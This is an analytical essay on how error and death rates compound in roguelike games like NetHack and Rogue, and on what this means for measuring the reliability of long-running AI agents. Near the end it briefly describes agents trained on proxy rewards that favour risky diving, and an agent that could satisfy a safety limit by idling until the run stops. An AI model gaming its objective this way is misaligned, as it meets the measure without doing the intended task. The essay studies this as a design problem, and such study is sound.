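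AutoAscend's hazard of 3.4 per 100,000 turns is therefore an average over the upper dungeon and is almost useless for predicting the hazard further down. A fair estimate for a whole run would need deaths and turns from each part of the dungeon, but AutoAscend has hardly any turns in the later parts. Waiting in a safe place also lowers the hazard per turn without bringing the character closer to the Amulet. The longest game on nethack.alt.org, by a player called fstd, had lasted 49 million turns as of June 2024, according to NetHackWiki. The hazard per turn calculated from that game would be tiny, but it would not help predict how often fstd wins ordinary games.

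Many language-model agents still score lower than AutoAscend. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had six current models play NetHack through the coding programs Claude Code and Codex. The models could revise their own notes and tools between rounds. In the last five rounds, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged about 6,000 points. The other five averaged less than 2,000, which NetHack players class as beginner level. AutoAscend's mean was 10,105. Only the large gaps are informative, because the set-ups differ and points are a crude measure of progress.

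GPT-6 Astra's win on its third attempt, which Kenny reported, allows a rough estimate of the death rate for a much stronger agent. The winning run lasted 37,140 turns. If the first two attempts ended in death, the estimate is at most 5.4 deaths per 100,000 turns, and counting the turns of the two lost runs would lower it. With only two deaths, the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The win rate is just as uncertain. It is hard to rule out a win rate of 1%, which would give a 3% chance of a win within three attempts, or one of 80%, which would give a 4% chance of losing the first two.

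### How many runs a comparison needs

Most agents rarely win, so a small number of runs gives a poor estimate of the win rate. Singh and colleagues used ten games per model in each round. That is enough to show a large change in score when they average over several rounds, and giving every model the same ten dungeons removes some of the luck. But ten games are far too few to compare win rates. An agent with a true win rate of 1% has a 90% chance of winning none of them, and an agent with a rate of 5% still has a 60% chance.

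Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent wins 1% or 5% of its runs. A common standard allows at most a 5% chance of crediting a 1% agent with the higher rate and requires at least an 80% chance of recognising a 5% agent. Meeting it takes about 110 runs, if four or more wins count as evidence for the higher rate. A 1% agent wins at least four of those runs less than 3% of the time, and a 5% agent does so about 81% of the time.

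Comparing two agents takes more runs, because the researcher has to estimate both win rates. For true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for the number of runs with each agent is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives the same 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. Distinguishing win rates of 1% and 5% takes about 280 runs with each agent, and an exact test for such small counts needs somewhat more. The weaker agent would win about three of its runs and the stronger one about fourteen.

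If an agent wins none of its n runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its win rate at about 3/n. Excluding a win rate of 5% therefore takes about 60 runs without a win, and excluding 1% takes about 300.

A researcher can use fewer runs by comparing hazards instead of wins, since nearly every run of a weak agent ends in a death that adds information. Over 40,000 turns, win rates of 1% and 5% correspond to hazards of 11.5 and 7.5 deaths per 100,000 turns. Telling these apart to the same standard takes about 170 deaths in total, or roughly 85 runs with each agent instead of 280. The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the hazard is constant throughout a run. AutoAscend would look like an agent that wins a quarter of its games by this method, so a researcher comparing hazards also has to check that both agents are getting deeper into the dungeon.

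## When errors do not compound evenly

The survival formula *S* = (1 − *h*)^*N* assumes that the hazard is the same at every step, that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at the next, and that errors cannot be repaired. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make all three assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* when they calculate how many steps a language model can complete at a given accuracy. They call the calculation illustrative, and their experiments contradict it. NetHack also violates all three assumptions, sometimes to the player's advantage.

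### Danger that varies within a run

Uneven danger alone does little damage to the formula. When the hazards are small, the chance of surviving a run depends only on their sum:

*S* ≈ exp(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_*N*)).

Suppose the chance of dying is 1 in 2,000 per turn for the first 1,000 turns of a run and 1 in 200,000 per turn for the other 39,000. Summed over all 40,000 turns, the hazard is 0.5 + 0.195 = 0.695, so the character survives about half of all runs. A constant hazard of one death per 57,700 turns gives the same survival rate.

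Predictions go wrong when someone measures the hazard in one part of a run and applies it to the rest. An experimenter who stopped every run at turn 1,000 would find a hazard of 1 in 2,000 per turn and predict that one run in about 500 million reaches turn 40,000, when in fact half of them do.

The distribution of danger also determines where better play helps most. In this example, halving the hazard in the first 1,000 turns raises the chance of survival from 50% to 64%, while halving the hazard in the other 39,000 turns raises that chance only to 55%.

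### The half-life hypothesis

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard explains why AI agents fail at long tasks. He used data from METR, a research organisation that had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each takes a human. Ord treats each minute of this human time as one step. If an agent has the same chance of failing at every step, its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, called the half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

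Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, all of which must succeed. In his model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The human results fitted less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant failure rate over time, they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

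Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*).

Here λ sets the time scale and the shape *k* determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if *k* = 1, rises if *k* is above 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew his hypothesis. He estimated *k* at about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for humans.

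With a shape of 0.6, the hazard falls by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete 20% of four-hour tasks, three times as many as under a constant hazard. It would do worse on short tasks, reaching a 99% success rate only at a length of about 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard.

A roguelike requires very high reliability at each step, which is where the curves differ most. Ord notes that METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and implies that agents can complete tasks twenty times as long with a 99% success rate. He concludes that nobody knows how agents perform at that level of reliability.

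### When the average falls but no run gets safer

A falling hazard can also result from averaging across runs. Suppose half of all runs have a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 per turn and the other half have a constant hazard of 1 in 20,000.

| Turn | Dangerous runs still alive | Safe runs still alive | Average hazard of the survivors, per 10,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 95% | 3.1 |
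| 3,000 | 5% | 86% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 61% | 0.5 |

The average risk falls to a fifth of its starting value in 3,000 turns because most of the dangerous runs have ended. By then, 95% of the surviving runs belong to the safe group. A player in a dangerous run is still in as much danger at turn 3,000 as at turn 1.

The mixture also lets many more runs last. About 7% of them reach turn 40,000, but if every run had the starting average of 5.3 deaths per 10,000 turns, fewer than one in a billion would. For a given average hazard at the start, the share of long survivors is always larger when some runs are more dangerous than others.

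Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper, since some tasks may be harder per minute than others. METR's curves plot success against the time a task takes humans, but the two-hour tasks are different from the one-hour ones. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that such a curve gives only a lower limit for the shape *k* within a task. For example, a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 could come from a hazard that falls slightly, stays constant or rises steeply, depending on how much the tasks differ. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

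### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once gives the missing information. Suppose a task has a constant hazard *Z*. One run of length *t* succeeds with probability e^(−*Zt*), and two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2*Zt*). A single run of an equally hard task twice as long has the same chance of success as those two runs. The two probabilities stay equal after averaging over easy and hard tasks, so if hazards are constant, agents should succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks as often as they succeed once on two-hour tasks.

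For a Weibull shape *k*, the matching single task is 2^(1/*k*) times as long. That is 3.2 times as long when the hazard falls with *k* = 0.6, and 1.4 times when it rises with *k* = 2.

Zhao applied this test to METR's two public data releases and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. When he compared runs started at different times, the 95% intervals pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in the older release. GPT-5, for example, succeeded twice on tasks of a given length about as often as it succeeded once on tasks 1.2 times as long. In the newer release, the same comparison was possible for five strong models and pointed to a rising hazard in three of them. When he used only tasks that METR had timed with human testers, the results did not rule out a constant hazard for any of the ten strong models.

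These results show a rising hazard only if a two-hour task is treated as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The data would look the same if longer tasks were harder per minute. Zhao's paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation, although its argument about constant hazards is short enough to check by hand. METR's data therefore do not support Ord's claim that hazards fall during a task, and they only weakly support the claim that hazards rise.

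A roguelike is better suited to this question because the experimenter can observe the same run at turn 1,000 and again at turn 3,000. NetHack's seeds also let the experimenter replay the same dungeon. In the mixed example above, 46% of all runs reach turn 3,000. If the danger depends on the seed, two runs on the same seed would both reach that turn in 37% of pairs, because both runs usually survive in a safe dungeon. If all seeds were equally dangerous and the hazard really fell during each run, both would survive in only 21% of pairs. Playing 100 seeds twice each would usually be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

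### Early deaths and the mid-game bump

In the records of real roguelikes, deaths become less common after the first few levels and then rise again. Roguelike Gallery's *Statistics of Early Roguelikes* (2015) covers *Rogue* and its early relatives, including over a thousand games of *Rogue* with no wins. Most games end either on the first three dungeon levels, usually at experience level 1, or in a second, broader cluster around dungeon level 8, which players who avoid a quick death usually reach.

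A mixture of weak and strong players, each with a constant risk of death per level, could explain the early spike but not the bump. Fewer characters reach level 8 than level 5, so if more die on level 8, it must be more dangerous for those who reach it. *Rogue*'s developers made the game harder from version 3 to version 5, and the bump shrank and moved to shallower levels. NetHack's logs have a similar peak at dungeon level 7.

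In 15 recent NetHack games by one player, DoktorL, the death rate fell steeply after the first 2,000 turns. Those opening turns add up to at most 30,000 across the 15 games and include four deaths, a rate of at least one per 7,500 turns. The other three deaths came in about 300,000 later turns, or about one per 100,000.

Part of this drop is probably real, since a new character has few hit points and little equipment. Some may come from differences between roles, or from games that DoktorL did not play seriously. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only seven deaths in total. Even so, an experimenter who watched only the first 2,000 turns would have badly underestimated this player.

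### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning to test whether a language model's errors are independent. The model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the experimenters name one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That means an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

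The error rate also rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its own previous total, so a wrong total carried forward did not count as a new error. The rise could have come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, they replaced the model's past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models got worse even when the history was correct, so length does some harm. Adding errors to the history reduced accuracy further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history but also got worse after a faulty one.

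The experimenters call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Repetition alone does not seem to be enough to cause the decline. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that when the model only has to write down a counter and add one to it at every step, the counter stays accurate where the running total fails. The paper attributes the difference to the lookup and two-digit addition that the total requires.

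Other studies report a similar decline, but their evidence is weaker. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) recorded 10,664 attempts by nine models at tasks such as keeping account balances or applying a series of edits to a text. In long attempts, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard.

In tasks like these, however, one wrong edit makes every later version of the text wrong. Suppose 100 agents each have a constant 2% chance per step of making such a mistake. About 82 still have the right text after 10 steps, but only about 55 do after 30. Accuracy falls even though no agent has become more error-prone. Mittal also found that a curve that assumes constant reliability per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, which is hard to reconcile with a per-step error rate that rises strongly.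 The models were also mostly old and small, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) compared ten open models on 396 tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the tasks that take a human up to five minutes. If a task of 30 to 120 minutes were like four of these short tasks in a row, the model should have completed 33% of the longer tasks, but it completed only 22%. The researchers conclude that its errors are correlated.

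That conclusion depends on treating a long task as four short ones. By human time, the long tasks are at least six times as long as the short ones, and six short tasks in a row would predict 19% success, below the actual result. The strongest models also did better than the rule predicts. DeepSeek V3 completed 93% of the short tasks, which would imply 74% of the long ones, but it completed 85%. Averaged over all ten models, success rose slightly from the long tasks (50.5%) to those of two hours or more (52.1%). The tasks at each length were different, so this study has the same identification problem as METR's curves.

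### What later models changed

Models that reason at length before they answer seem much less affected by their earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with the "thinking" versions of Qwen3, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every previous answer was wrong. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of likely continuations, and their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet did 432, while DeepSeek-V3, which answered without written reasoning, did no more than six.

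Reasoning has not removed the problem everywhere. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight kinds of reasoning problem and found that failed attempts in the text lowered performance by 10 to 20%. The new errors were structurally similar to the old ones. Neither telling the model that the earlier attempt was wrong nor having it successfully check the attempt itself eliminated the effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers in the conversation can mislead even models that were confident at first. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

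The results may differ because the tasks do. A model that adds numbers can treat each turn as a fresh sum, but a model that is shown a failed proof has to decide which parts to keep. NetHack is more like the proof task, because an agent needs its history to know where the stairs are and which potion it has identified, so it cannot ignore what it wrote earlier.

Deleting the history is also risky, because it can remove facts the agent still needs along with old mistakes. Deletion reduced self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but in Mittal's tasks, shortening the history made success fall faster as the number of steps grew.

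In a roguelike, self-conditioning matters only for errors that the character survives, because a fatal error ends the run. Suppose a run has 2,000 dangerous decisions and the character dies only after three errors in a row. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of error, the agent survives 99.8% of runs. Now suppose each error raises the chance of an error at the next decision to 30%. The overall error rate rises only from 1% to 1.4%, but the agent survives just 17% of its runs. Counting errors alone would therefore miss most of the danger, so an experimenter would also have to record how closely they follow one another.

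### Hit points as a buffer

Some errors can be repaired even in pure reasoning, so the premise that none can is too strict. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted an error into a chain of reasoning that had led to a correct answer, then made the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without addressing it in 45%, and ended with a wrong answer in 28%.

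In NetHack, hit points provide a similar tolerance, and we can calculate how much they help by modeling a long fight as a random walk. A character with 50 hit points facing blows of 5 has a reserve of 10 blows. In each exchange, the character either loses one blow's worth of hit points, with probability *q*, or regains the same amount through healing, with probability *p* = 1 − *q*.

Let *r* be the chance that the reserve ever falls one unit below its present level. It falls at once with probability *q*. Otherwise it rises by one, and then has to fall by two units to get there, which has probability *r*². Hence

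*r* = *q* + *pr*².

The solutions are *r* = 1 and *r* = *q*/*p*, and the second applies if *p* is greater than *q*. A character with a reserve of *n* blows has to lose one unit *n* times over to die, so the chance of ever dying is (*q*/*p*)^*n*. The table uses *p* = 0.55, which gives the character a slight advantage.

| Reserve, in blows | Chance of ever dying, with no maximum on hit points | Average exchanges before death, if the reserve is also the maximum |
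|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 45 |
| 10 | 13% | 254 |
| 20 | 1.8% | 2,790 |
| 40 | 0.03% | 168,000 |

The last column is closer to NetHack, where healing stops at the character's maximum. Such a character will eventually die if the fight never ends, but doubling the reserve from 10 to 20 blows makes them last eleven times as long, and doubling it again multiplies that time by sixty. A modest gain in hit points can therefore reduce the risk of death far more than a modest gain in skill.

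How much the buffer helps depends on the odds. If *p* is 0.45 instead of 0.55, the character loses ground on average, and doubling the reserve from 10 to 20 blows extends the average fight only from 61 to 156 exchanges. The buffer also shrinks with depth. If deeper monsters hit twice as hard, a reserve of 10 blows becomes a reserve of 5, and the character would last 45 exchanges instead of 254.

Hit points give no protection against a cockatrice corpse and little against blows in quick succession. A character paralysed by a floating eye may take many blows in a row with no chance to heal, so the random walk no longer describes the fight.

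### Drifting into unfamiliar positions

Errors can compound faster than the survival formula implies when an agent learns by copying recorded play, a method called imitation learning. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed why in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. The learner practises on positions that the expert reached, so a mistake may take it to a position for which it has no example to copy. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the positions it practised on.

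*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the calculation. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε per step until its first mistake, and does everything wrong afterwards. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1), and it spoils the remaining *H* − *t* + 1 steps of a task of length *H*. Adding this up over all steps gives about

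ε*H*²/2

wrong steps, as long as ε*H* is small. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error and a task of 1,000 steps, that is about 50 wrong steps on average. A learner that always found its way back would make 0.1. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the expected number of wrong steps by four instead of two.

The square of *H* is a worst case, although the 2020 paper proves that no learning method can avoid it without further assumptions, even if the learner can interact with the game. To remedy this, Ross and Bagnell trained the learner over several episodes of interaction, so that it also practiced in positions that its own mistakes led to. They tested this on a kart-racing game and *Mario Bros.*, where a player can usually recover from a mistake.

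In a roguelike, the danger of drift comes from mistakes that leave a learner alive but in a bad position, such as low on health on a level too deep for its experience. A learner that dies at its first mistake has no time to drift. AutoAscend's recorded games contain little play on deep levels, so an agent that copied the bot would soon have few examples to follow if it fell through a trapdoor.

An agent's chance of surviving a long game can depend heavily on whether it returns to familiar positions. Suppose an agent has no risk of dying in familiar positions, but strays into an unfamiliar one about once every 10,000 turns and then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each turn until it returns. It survives about 70% of 40,000-turn runs if it takes 100 turns on average to return, but only 2% if it never returns.

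Language models learn from much more than recorded play, but their long runs can show a similar split. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the model running out of room for text. Chen and colleagues conclude that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

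### Which departures help a long run

Healing and growing hit points help every run because they let a character survive mistakes that the formula treats as fatal. Differences between runs increase the number of characters that survive for a long time, but they don't help a player who gets a dangerous dungeon. Self-conditioning and drift do the most harm in long runs, where they turn small errors into clusters that use up the character's hit points. Deeper levels add to the harm because each blow takes away more hit points.

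For a skilled human, the helpful effects seem to outweigh the harmful ones. DoktorL's hazard after turn 2,000 was less than a tenth of what it was before, even though the later turns include the deepest and most dangerous parts of the dungeon. No comparable record exists for a language model, and one winning run by GPT-6 Astra is not enough to establish whether its hazard falls in the same way. An agent that plays the opening well but cannot recover from a bad position could have a hazard that rises over the game, and short test runs would then make it look safer than it is.

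## Judging danger and deciding when to retreat

A player can recover from a bad position only if they notice it while they can still act. A player who judges a fight by the monster's average damage may notice too late.

Suppose a character has 20 hit points and expects to face three more attacks before killing a monster. Each attack has a 60% chance to hit, and a hit does damage equal to the total of two six-sided dice, which averages 7. The expected loss is 3 × 0.6 × 7 = 12.6 hit points, which would leave the character with 7.4. But the character still dies in about 16% of such fights.

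| Attacks that hit | How often this happens | Chance that the damage reaches 20 | Share of all fights that end in death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 35.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 43.2% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Three | 21.6% | 63.7% | 13.8% |

A monster that always hit for exactly 4 would do nearly the same average damage, 12 hit points in three attacks, but could not kill this character. If *D* is the damage still to come and *H* is the character's hit points, the player needs to estimate the probability that *D* ≥ *H*, which the average of *D* does not determine.

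A 16% risk of death in a single fight is too high for a player who wants to survive 90% of runs, because it exceeds the 10% risk allowed for all 40,000 turns together. A character who takes four such fights has slightly less than an even chance of surviving them all.

### When to leave

At each turn of a fight, the player should compare the chance of death from fighting on, leaving now and leaving a turn later. In practice nobody knows how many more attacks a fight will take, so suppose the character strikes first each turn and has a one in three chance of killing the monster. If the monster survives, it attacks as before. The table gives the chance of death from 20 hit points for different numbers of attacks faced while escaping.

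| Choice | Escape works at once | Escape costs two attacks | Escape costs three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Strike once more, then leave | 0% | 11% | 24% |
| Fight to the end | 14% | 14% | 14% |

If the enemy would get two attacks during the escape, the character should leave now. If it would get three, fighting to the end is slightly safer, and striking once more before leaving is the worst choice because it gives the enemy a fourth attack.

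A player who can escape immediately can fight the monster without risk until hit points fall to 12, because it does at most 12 damage per attack, and may win before then. Waiting that long is dangerous if the monster gets two attacks during the escape. The chance of dying while escaping is then 2% at 20 hit points, 12% at 16, 29% at 12 and 55% at 8. A player should therefore consider the available escape as well as the monster when choosing how many hit points to retreat at.

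The comparison so far covers only the fight, but a monster left alive may block the only way forward or be waiting when the character returns. A fuller rule multiplies the chance of surviving each choice by the chance of winning the run from the resulting position. In the two-attack case, the character survives 98% of immediate retreats and 86% of fights to the end. Fighting is therefore right only if a character who survives is at least 14% more likely, in relative terms, to win the run after killing the monster than after retreating.

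### Means of escape

Stairs don't use up an item and work any number of times, but the character has to reach them. A monster no faster than the character has to spend its moves following, while a faster one can attack on the way. A monster next to the character also follows the character up or down the stairs, so taking them may only move the fight to another level. Stairs help more against a group, because any monster that isn't adjacent stays behind. A player who fights on a staircase can leave in one action.

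Writing "Elbereth" on the floor lets the character stay where it is and rest. According to the game's Guidebook, as quoted by Nepveu, most monsters will not attack "hand-to-hand". Humans and minotaurs ignore the word, and an archer or spellcaster may still attack from a distance. The method suits a player who has decided to stop fighting because, according to NetHack Wiki's *E square*, attacking a monster from the square erases the engraving immediately and lowers the character's alignment record, a measure of standing with its god, by 5.

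How fast the character can write also matters. NetHackWiki distinguishes an instantaneous engraving, which takes effect before the monsters' next move, from slower ones that leave the character helpless while writing. Some harnesses also make engraving harder. In the one *PRO-LONG* describes, each action is a single keypress, so writing the word takes at least eleven actions. A model can send them all in one batch there, but in a harness that accepts only one command at a time, it has to follow the plan correctly through eleven separate decisions.

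Prayer can restore a dying character to full health, but only if the prayer timeout is low enough and neither Luck nor the alignment record is negative. The timeout starts at about 300, falls by one each turn and rises again after a prayer, according to NetHack Wiki's *Prayer*. A character in major trouble can pray safely once it is at 200 or less, according to NetHackWiki, so prayer is unsafe for roughly the first hundred turns of a run. Some roles start with an alignment record of 0, so a new character who attacks from an Elbereth square can lose the engraving's protection and the ability to pray safely at the same time.

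In the NetHack 3.6.6 source code hosted by DragonFly BSD, low hit points count as major trouble only at 5 or fewer, or at or below some fraction of the maximum. That fraction is one seventh in the code of a related version on Fandom. A character with a maximum of 25 hit points therefore has to be down to 5 before it can pray for healing.

Many characters die before their hit points fall that low. Suppose the character from the example has 7 of a maximum 25 hit points. If the monster's next attack hits, it has a 58% chance of killing the character and a 42% chance of leaving them with 1 to 5 hit points, where prayer would work. A player who plans to pray "when it gets bad" is therefore in most danger just above the threshold, and should use another escape there.

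Reading a scroll of teleportation takes one action and moves the character to a random place on the same level, away from any adjacent monsters. Some levels block teleportation, and a blind character normally cannot read a scroll. There may be other monsters near the new location, though few are likely to be adjacent on arrival. The supply is limited, so the player also has to decide whether to use a scroll now or save it for emergencies that may come later in the run.

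These escapes tend to disappear together during a fight. As hit points fall, the character can survive fewer attacks on the way to the stairs. More monsters may arrive and surround it, blocking the way. Confusion makes the character move in random directions, and paralysis prevents it from acting at all. Prayer is the exception because it becomes available only when the character is nearly dead, which tempts players to wait for it.

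### What caution costs

Retreating too often can also lose a run. In older versions of NetHack, a character at experience level 1 regains about one hit point every 15 turns, so recovering 12.6 hit points takes about 190 turns and uses about a quarter of the nutrition in a food ration. A new monster appears about every 70 turns on average, so two or three may arrive in that time. The opponent can heal too. A character who flees from everything also gains no experience, and has to face the same monsters later with no better chance against them.

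At one death per 57,700 turns, the rate at which half of all 40,000-turn runs survive, resting for 190 turns carries about a 0.3% risk of death. A retreat that lowers the chance of death from 14% to 2% removes far more risk than the rest adds. But a player who retreats from a hundred trivial fights and rests each time adds 19,000 turns to the run, and about a 28% chance of dying in them. These figures probably overstate the risk, because resting in a well-chosen place is safer than the average turn, but they leave out the food eaten while resting.

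The case against caution is therefore strongest for small risks, where retreating lowers the chance of death by a fraction of a percent but takes hundreds of turns, and weak for fights that have a real chance of killing the character. A sensible player might ignore a jackal while at full health but leave immediately when a soldier ant has taken half of a weak character's hit points, even though both monsters are common on the upper levels.

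### How the objective changes the choice

The discussion so far has assumed that the player wants to win. Researchers usually measure agents by something other than wins, because most agents never win and researchers would learn nothing from a score of zero in every run.

A BALROG progression score never falls during a run, so going down another staircase can only raise it or leave it unchanged, even if the character dies on arrival. Suppose an agent that dives never wins, but scores 12% in a quarter of its runs and 2% in the rest, for an average of 4.5%. A careful agent that scores 2% in 99 of 100 runs and wins the other, which counts as 100%, averages just under 3%. A researcher choosing by average progression would pick the diving agent, even though only the careful one ever wins.

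NetHack's own points have a similar effect early in a run, because the game gives 50 points for each dungeon level below the first. In one game that Singh and colleagues describe, an early version of their Claude Opus 5.5 agent dug down to dungeon level 11 while at experience level 1, with a maximum of 18 hit points, and died with a score of 576. By the game's formula, 500 of those points were for depth.

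An agent can also score points by being patient. The same agent later followed its own rule of digging down if it had a digging tool and otherwise killing monsters first to gain experience. Its average score rose sharply at one later stage, mostly because of three of its ten games, in which it had no digging tool and stayed to fight. Three games are weak evidence for a strategy, especially when they were noticed because they went well, but they suggest that diving is not always the best way to collect points, even for an agent with no realistic chance of winning.

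Training by reinforcement learning can add a further bias toward the near future. Most such methods use a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which they multiply a reward for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.999, a reward that is 693 steps away counts for half its value, and one that is 40,000 steps away counts for

0.999^40,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−18

of it. To such an agent, winning NetHack is worth practically nothing at the start of a run. The factor has the same effect on the calculation as a 1 in 1,000 chance at every step that the run ends for no reason, and against that background a smaller real danger hardly shows.

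Suppose a safe strategy earns one point per step, and a risky one earns 1.2 points per step with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death at each step. With a discount factor of 0.999, the safe strategy is worth 1,000 points and the risky one about 1,090, so the agent learns the risky one. It then has less than a 2% chance of surviving 40,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99999, the safe strategy is worth about nine times as much as the risky one.

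A researcher could raise the discount factor, but rewards from far in the future make learning slower and noisier. The researcher could instead reward the agent for steps that usually lead toward a win. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* trains its language agent mainly on a task scored by NetHack points and also reports progression. Any such substitute reward can teach the agent to take risks that a player who wanted to win would refuse.

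A designer can also limit the chance of death directly, for example by asking for the highest score among strategies that keep it below 10% over the whole run. An agent with this objective would refuse the 14% fight in the earlier example, whatever the prize. It could accept the 2% retreat, which would use up nearly a fifth of the allowed risk.

An agent can satisfy a limit of this kind by standing still near the entrance until the experimenter stops the run, so the objective must also reward progress. The limit also doesn't help when a character is cornered and every choice carries a 50% risk, so the designer needs a second rule for that case, such as choosing the smallest risk. Maximising the chance of winning avoids both problems, because a character who never moves can't win, and a cornered one can still prefer a 50% chance of winning to a 40% one. But that chance is hard to estimate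 when the agent has few or no wins to learn from.

A prompt can set the objective for a language model not trained on the game. *PRO-LONG* tells the model to maximise its "chance of eventually ascending" and to descend "when prepared", but scores it by progression. The prompt also advises the model to avoid trading attacks at low hit points when it could escape, and not to rest while a hostile monster is near. The coding agents received this advice both with and without the searchable log. The plain BALROG agent did not receive it, but it also had no tools, so the results do not show whether the advice made any agent retreat sooner.

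### Explicit rules: Rog-O-Matic

Researchers carefully studied the choice between fighting and fleeing long before language models. *ROG-O-MATIC* (Mauldin, Jacobson and colleagues, 1984) describes a program that played *Rogue* with 12,000 lines of code and no search through possible futures. The researchers judged such a search infeasible because the player may have 500 possible actions at a time, each of which can lead to thousands of different states.

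Rog-O-Matic consists of groups of rules called experts, arranged roughly by how much each contributes to survival. If the close-combat expert calls for a response to a monster, that overrides another expert's decision to pick up an object. During a fight, the program works out the monster's strength, its direction and the number of turns until it arrives. An expert called battlestations then decides whether to attack, use a magic item or retreat.

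Under one published rule, a program considers running away when the character could die within one turn and is not close to full health. It does not run if the character is confused, is being held, or has nowhere to run. It never runs from a dragon, because the dragon would breathe fire at the character's back. A character standing in a doorway waits until the monster is adjacent before running, so that it can shoot arrows while the monster approaches.

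If the program cannot run and an adjacent monster could kill it within one turn, another rule makes it read a scroll of teleportation, if it has one. Running uses up no items, so the program tries that first and saves the scroll. In the dice example, the program could die within one turn when it has 12 hit points or fewer. That threshold suits an escape that works at once, but it is rather late for one that exposes the program to two more attacks.

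These rules depend on knowing how dangerous each monster is. Early versions of the program used a hand-entered table of monster strengths. When a new release of *Rogue* changed the monsters, Mauldin and colleagues replaced the table with a routine that estimated each monster's strength from fights and kept the estimates from game to game. They wanted the program to keep working when the monsters changed, but did not expect it to play better, because the old table had been perfectly accurate.

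Over about two months in early 1983, Rog-O-Matic was compared with 15 of the best *Rogue* players at the university where it was developed. The program had the highest median score and the seventh-highest best score. It also won at least two versions of the game. According to Roguelike Gallery's notes, a median of about 700 points counted as excellent in the 1983 comparison, but the best players on the site's own server later had medians of around 1,200.

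The comparison shows that fixed rules can match strong human players in a simpler roguelike. It does not isolate the effect of the rules for fleeing, because Rog-O-Matic also had a fast route planner and good records of its equipment. Scores in *Rogue* depend mainly on gold, so they measure survival only indirectly.

Mauldin and colleagues reported cases where the program's rules failed. When it faced several monsters, it fought the most dangerous one first, and they write that in some situations this "fails miserably", which in *Rogue* usually means death. The program could also pursue only one aim at a time, so it ran past useful objects on its escape route. A few well-chosen rules can handle common emergencies and still fail when two dangers combine. Later NetHack bots also have emergency rules, which must cover more cases.

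### How language models retreat

No published study appears to have measured how often language models retreat from a roguelike fight at the right time. The evidence is mostly anecdotes, plus scores that also reflect many other abilities.

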